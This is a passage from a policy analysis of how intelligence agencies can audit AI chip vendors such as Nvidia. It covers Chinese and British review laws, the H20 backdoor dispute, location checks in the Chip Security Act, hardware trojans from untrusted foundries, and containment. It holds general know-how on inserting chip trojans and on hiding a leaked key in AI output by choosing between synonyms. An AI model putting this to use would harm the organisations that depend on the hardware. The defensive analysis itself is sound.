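An audit of controls could still help an agency. An auditor could check who can alter a model's weights, whether one engineer can sign firmware alone, and whether anyone would notice an intruder in the build system. The auditor would not look for a function that the company itself had approved, and the agency would benefit only if it could see the findings. The companies have not publicly promised to share them with intelligence agencies.

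### British and Chinese rules

British law also concentrates on suppliers, though it formally lists product quality as a factor. Under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, ministers can restrict a company's equipment in public networks, as they did with Huawei's. They may consider the quality, reliability and security of its products, as well as who owns the company and which foreign government could give it orders. For other government purchases, the Procurement Act 2023 lets ministers bar a supplier on national security grounds. Neither law requires a laboratory to examine the product first, and no general rule would create a centre like Huawei's for an AI supplier.

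China's cybersecurity review measures require operators of critical infrastructure to apply for a government review before they buy a network product that could affect national security. Reviewers consider whether the product could let someone illegally control or disrupt the infrastructure, and whether politics, diplomacy or trade could interrupt the product's supply. A supplier can therefore fail the review even if its product has no fault.

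In May 2023 the Chinese regulator announced that products from Micron, an American memory-chip maker, had serious security problems, and told infrastructure operators to stop buying them. It published no technical evidence. The decision came seven months after the United States tightened controls on chip exports to China, and outsiders still cannot tell whether the reviewers found a flaw or the government was retaliating.

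## What can a buyer do when a vendor will not open its product?

A buyer can ask for just enough access to answer a particular question. If the vendor refuses, the buyer can choose another maker, check the product against a rival's, or limit the damage the product could do. Nvidia is the most important case because so many AI systems depend on its chips and it keeps their designs secret. China has accused the company of hiding tracking and shutdown functions in one chip, and members of the US Congress want location checks for the chips it exports.

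### Four levels of access

| What the vendor provides | Questions the buyer can answer | What stays open | Cost in secrecy | Cost in staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finished product | Do two units differ? Does the product contact anyone during a test? | Functions that stay inactive | None | None |
| Documents and test interfaces | Which remote functions and debug modes does the vendor admit to? Does the product behave as described? | Functions missing from the documents | Moderate, since rivals could learn about features and attackers about the interfaces | Engineers to answer questions |
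| Source code in a controlled room | Does the firmware contain a command to report a location or shut down? | Whether the product runs that code; anything in the circuits | High, since reviewers could remember or leak the code | A secure room, and engineers who can explain the code |
| Full design and build records | Did the vendor build the installed firmware from that code? Does the silicon match the design? | Functions in the design that no reviewer recognises | Very high, since the records could help a rival copy the product | A team to prepare the records for every version |

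Test interfaces can be more useful than manuals, because they let an auditor read a chip's internal state while it runs. An attacker could use them the same way, so manufacturers usually disable them before shipping. A vendor could lend the auditor a few unlocked chips, but the auditor would then have to show that the locked chips are otherwise the same.

Huawei gave its British evaluation centre access to source code in a controlled room. The centre struggled for a long time to match that code to the installed programs, which is the main reason for a buyer to ask for build records too.

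*An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) lists the main records that a chip company creates: the design code, the netlist of gates and wires, and the layout file for the foundry. An auditor who has all three can check each against the next, then compare the layout with microscope images of the chip. A mismatch between the code and the netlist would point to the design tool, and one between the layout and the silicon would point to the foundry.

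Nvidia could not hand over all these records without the agreement of each company that owns part of the information. Some of the blocks in its chips belong to other companies, such as Arm, and the layout reveals details of TSMC's manufacturing process.

Staff time is probably a smaller obstacle than secrecy, at least for questions about documents. If 20 large customers each sent 100 questions about every monthly release, and each question took an engineer an hour, the answers would take 24,000 hours a year. That is about 14 full-time engineers, which a company of Nvidia's size could easily afford. Source-code rooms for 20 customers would cost far more, which is one reason for customers to share a single outside review.

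Nvidia already publishes parts of several levels, including its attestation manuals and some driver source code. It may show intelligence agencies more in private, but neither Nvidia nor the agencies have said so.

An agency that can't get the source code can still ask for something narrower, such as a written list from Nvidia of every way that a message from outside the server can change what the GPU does. The list would not prove that no other way exists. But the agency could test the listed functions, and if it later found an unlisted one, it could take Nvidia to court for breaking its promise.

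### China's accusation about the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over concerns that someone could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with American export limits, and the US government had allowed sales to resume about two weeks earlier. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reports that the regulator demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting material. Citing unnamed American AI experts, the regulator said Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and disable chips. It also pointed to calls in Congress for tracking.

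Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* repeats the denial and describes "independent validation" as a good way to secure products, but cites no independent test of the H20.

Neither side appears to have published any technical evidence. The regulator's argument concerned what Nvidia knew how to build, not what was in the H20. Nvidia's later software for estimating the location of its GPUs suggests the regulator was right about part of the technology, but doesn't show that the company had hidden anything similar in a chip.

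China could prove its accusation much more easily than Nvidia could disprove it.

| Evidence | Who could produce it | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration, which other laboratories can repeat, of an H20 reporting its location or shutting down on command | Anyone with an H20 | The function exists |
| A recording of all traffic to and from an H20 server over several months | Anyone with an H20 | The chip did not visibly contact anyone in that time |
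| A decompiled copy of the firmware with no such command | Anyone who can read the firmware | The function is probably not in that version of the firmware |
| Source code and a matching rebuild | Nvidia, with outside reviewers | The installed firmware contains only what the reviewers read |
| Design files and microscope images of sample chips | Nvidia and TSMC, with an outside laboratory | The sampled circuits match a design that reviewers have examined |

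Chinese companies had bought H20s before the United States blocked sales in April 2025, so Chinese laboratories could have attempted the first three. Their silence is weak evidence in Nvidia's favour, because they may not have looked, may have missed a dormant function, or may have found something the Chinese government preferred to keep secret.

An H20 has no antenna or internet connection of its own, so a remote command would have to pass through the server that houses it. On an isolated network, the command could arrive only in data that someone brought in. A chip that needed regular permission from Nvidia to keep working would stop there, and its owner would notice.

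Even with full access to an H20, a buyer could not rule out later changes to how it behaves. Nvidia signs the firmware, so an update could add a shutdown command to a chip that never had one. A buyer worried about this needs control over updates as well as evidence about the current version.

Nvidia can also withdraw the certificate that a GPU uses for attestation, a power it documents openly. If a customer's system refuses to run GPUs without a valid certificate, withdrawing the certificate could in effect take a chip out of service. An auditor should ask what would happen if Nvidia did this by mistake or under orders.

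### Location checks for exported chips

The main US proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling. The bill would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory checks for exported advanced AI chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, lists three possible methods: data centre inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips themselves.

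The last method uses signal delay to work out how far away a chip could be, since no signal can travel faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of round-trip delay. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer.

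A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. A chip that never answers may be in China, in storage, broken or on an isolated network. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from September 2026, therefore recommends combining these signals with physical inspections. It concludes that the system would be affordable and would give investigators useful leads, but that its serious shortcomings have received too little attention.

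The bill came close to passing in late 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved attaching it and two other chip bills to the annual defence act. Faisal writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as calling this his first show of support. As of early December, Congress had not passed the defence act.

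Nvidia has begun tracking some chips before the law requires it. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI, known as neoclouds, must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been optional. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), a small program on the customer's server collects data about the GPUs. The system combines this data with communication delays to estimate each GPU's location, and it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Prokerala's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) adds that the results are for audits by the Commerce Department.

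### Whether location checks add risk

The chip industry and the bill's supporters disagree about whether the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, but Nvidia has not confirmed this to him in writing or in public. The spread of Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable, but it does not show that the method would work against a determined smuggler, who controls the server on which the software runs.

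Nvidia has published an objection to controls built into the hardware. The company calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and warns that attackers would find it. Its main example is the Clipper chip of 1993, an NSA-designed encryption chip that let the government obtain users' keys.

The Clipper example supports only part of the argument, because it is better evidence that users can evade a built-in control than that outsiders can take it over. Its best-known flaw, which the researcher Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. A 16-bit checksum protected the field that agents needed to find the key, and a user could forge the checksum by trying enough values. The example therefore also raises the question of whether users could evade location checks.

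A chip that reports its location is also much less dangerous than one that someone can switch off. An attacker who broke into a system that only receives reports would learn where the chips were, but if the system also granted permission to run, the attacker could stop every chip that depended on it. Foster plans to propose something closer to this second system in 2027, in which a server would have to verify a GPU's licence before the GPU could connect. Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure applies far more to that plan than to the Chip Security Act.

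Nvidia distinguishes hardwired controls from software that customers choose to use. That distinction became weaker when Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some companies, although those companies know about the tracking.

CSET recommends that a single body know where each chip is supposed to be and that a certified third party run the servers. For intelligence agencies, the main danger is that a foreign spy could obtain the location records and learn how many AI chips an allied agency had and where. British and other allied agencies would be more exposed than American ones because the bill covers chips shipped abroad. Allied agencies could ask for physical inspections instead, since chips on an isolated network could not answer the signals anyway.

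American agencies should still ask whether Nvidia puts the same function into chips it sells in the United States. Even a location function that the buyer knows about adds code that the auditor has to examine. It also creates routine traffic to an outside server, and another function could hide data in that traffic.

### The espionage allegations at Nvidia

On 8 November 2026, Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. He had admitted to an extramarital affair. The New York Times reported that the woman was a Chinese citizen and that US intelligence had determined she was gathering information for Beijing, according to an Associated Press explainer, *What we know* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the allegation a smear. The board said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone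 had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets, and President Trump said the FBI was looking into the matter.

Huang left his post that month and returned 11 days later, on 23 November. *The Jensen Huang Scandal Is Getting Worse* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a later New York Times report that the woman had been in touch with an officer of the Ministry of State Security, a Chinese spy agency, between early 2025 and autumn 2026. The public does not know what information she obtained, if any.

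The published allegations concern espionage and smuggling. The woman had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company that has faced claims that it illegally sent Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed has said there was no evidence of this. Nobody appears to have publicly alleged that she or anyone else tampered with Nvidia's chips, firmware or designs.

An agency that uses Nvidia's products still has reason to ask who could reach the design files, the build servers and the signing keys. The auditor should concentrate on those people because a chief executive doesn't normally edit circuit designs or sign firmware. Stolen design files would help an attacker work out where to put a trojan later, although the theft itself would not alter any chip. Nvidia has since created a vice president's post for intelligence and national security and said its chief security officer would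 report directly to Huang, but reporting directly to the board would be more useful for an investigation that involves Huang himself.

### When the vendor still refuses

If the vendor won't provide enough access to answer an important question, an agency has three main choices.

| Response | Main cost | What it protects against | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy only from trusted makers | A smaller choice of chips, often older ones | A hostile manufacturer | Insiders and intruders at the trusted company |
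| Use independent suppliers and compare results | More hardware, and another product to audit | Wrong answers caused by one supplier's product | Parts that the suppliers share; leaks that leave the answers unchanged |
| Assume compromise and isolate the system | Slower work and delayed updates | Remote control and large-scale theft | Wrong answers, shutdowns and small leaks |

### Trusted makers

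The Defense Department has run a trusted foundry programme since the early 2000s, in which it accredits factories to make sensitive chips. IBM was the programme's main supplier of advanced chips until 2015, when it sold its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, whose majority owner was an Abu Dhabi government fund. GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced processes in 2018, so it cannot make a current AI processor.

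A government could build its own chip factory, but Trippel and colleagues cite an estimate that a leading-edge one would cost $15 billion to $20 billion by 2020. The secret $9 billion that the White House approved for the intelligence agencies' chips would not have paid for it. The factory would also need thousands of specialists and enough orders to keep it busy.

A chip company can instead make its design harder for an untrusted foundry to alter. To add a trojan, an attacker needs empty space for its gates, a route for its wires and somewhere to attach it to an important circuit. Designers can fill the empty space and crowd wires around the sensitive parts. Trippel and colleagues measured how well such defences work on more than 60 layouts of a processor and two accelerators. Some had no effect, and even the effective ones left tens to thousands of ways to insert a trojan.

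The study covers only trojans that add circuitry. In 2019 its authors knew of no stealthy, controllable trojan that worked by replacing existing parts. In 2026 other researchers described swapping gates for look-alikes. These swaps need no empty space or new wires, so filling the chip would not stop them, though ordinary testing could.

Trusting a maker also does not verify a particular product, as the SolarWinds and Juniper cases showed. An agency can keep costs down by using trusted factories only for small, critical parts, such as the chip that encrypts data or controls what leaves the network. Those parts do not need the most advanced manufacturing process.

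### Independent suppliers

An agency could run the same model on Nvidia chips and on chips from AMD, Google or Amazon, then compare the results. If one chip has a hidden function that changes the model's answers, the results should differ. The agency would need a third supplier's chips to see which one is the exception, and it would still have to find out why.

The buyer can feed the first chip's answer to the second chip and calculate how likely the second chip would have been to produce each word. Any very unlikely word deserves investigation. This works better than comparing the two chips' final texts, which would produce many false alarms because different chips round numbers differently, and a tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. It is also faster, because the second chip can check the words in parallel.

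The agency can recheck a random sample of answers instead of repeating every job. If it rechecks 1% of all answers and a hidden function has changed 100, it has a 63% chance of rechecking at least one changed answer. With 300 changed answers, the chance is 95%. But if the function changes only one answer, about one particular person, the agency has a 99% chance of never rechecking it. Rechecking every answer in the most sensitive work would solve that problem but cost more.

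A weakness of this approach is that the suppliers are less independent than they appear. TSMC makes advanced chips for both Nvidia and AMD, a few companies make the memory for both, and both design their chips with tools from the same few software firms. The two systems may also run the same version of PyTorch. They run the same model weights, so a backdoor in the weights would produce the same bad answer on both.

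Comparing answers also misses functions that do not change them. A chip that leaked data would pass, and so would one designed to shut down on command. A second supplier is still valuable if one supplier's chips shut down, because the agency would have working machines left.

### Isolation and containment

In his paper for Brookings, John Villasenor argues that defence buyers should plan how to stay secure when compromised hardware gets past their checks. He thinks such hardware will inevitably enter the defence supply chain. Larger and more international design teams create more opportunities to hide something in a chip, and he infers from the history of cybersecurity that attackers will use them.

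Nobody has confirmed a malicious circuit in a commercial AI chip, so calling compromise "inevitable" goes further than the public evidence. An agency still has reason to plan for compromise, because its audit could miss something and the consequences could be serious. The same precautions limit the damage from ordinary flaws, which are certain to exist.

Containment means giving each machine as little access as possible. The agency can keep different secrets on separate servers, so that a compromised chip has access to only one part of the agency's work. It can block direct connections between the servers and route all results through a checkpoint built from different hardware. It can also keep the AI from acting alone on anything important, and have people check its conclusions against the original intelligence.

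Limits on outgoing data are effective against bulk theft. If a server may send out only one megabyte a day, a hidden function would need about 2,700 years to send a one-terabyte archive, even if it used the whole allowance. But a 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes, which the function could hide in a single report, for instance by choosing between synonyms. So the agency should keep its most valuable short secrets, such as keys and the names of sources, off the AI server whenever the work allows.

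Containment makes the system less useful. Analysts want AI that can search every archive at once and find connections between them, which containment is designed to prevent. Each compartment also needs its own servers, which are expensive and often idle. Agencies under pressure to adopt AI quickly may grant exceptions until little of the isolation is left, so auditors should review the exceptions as carefully as the hardware.
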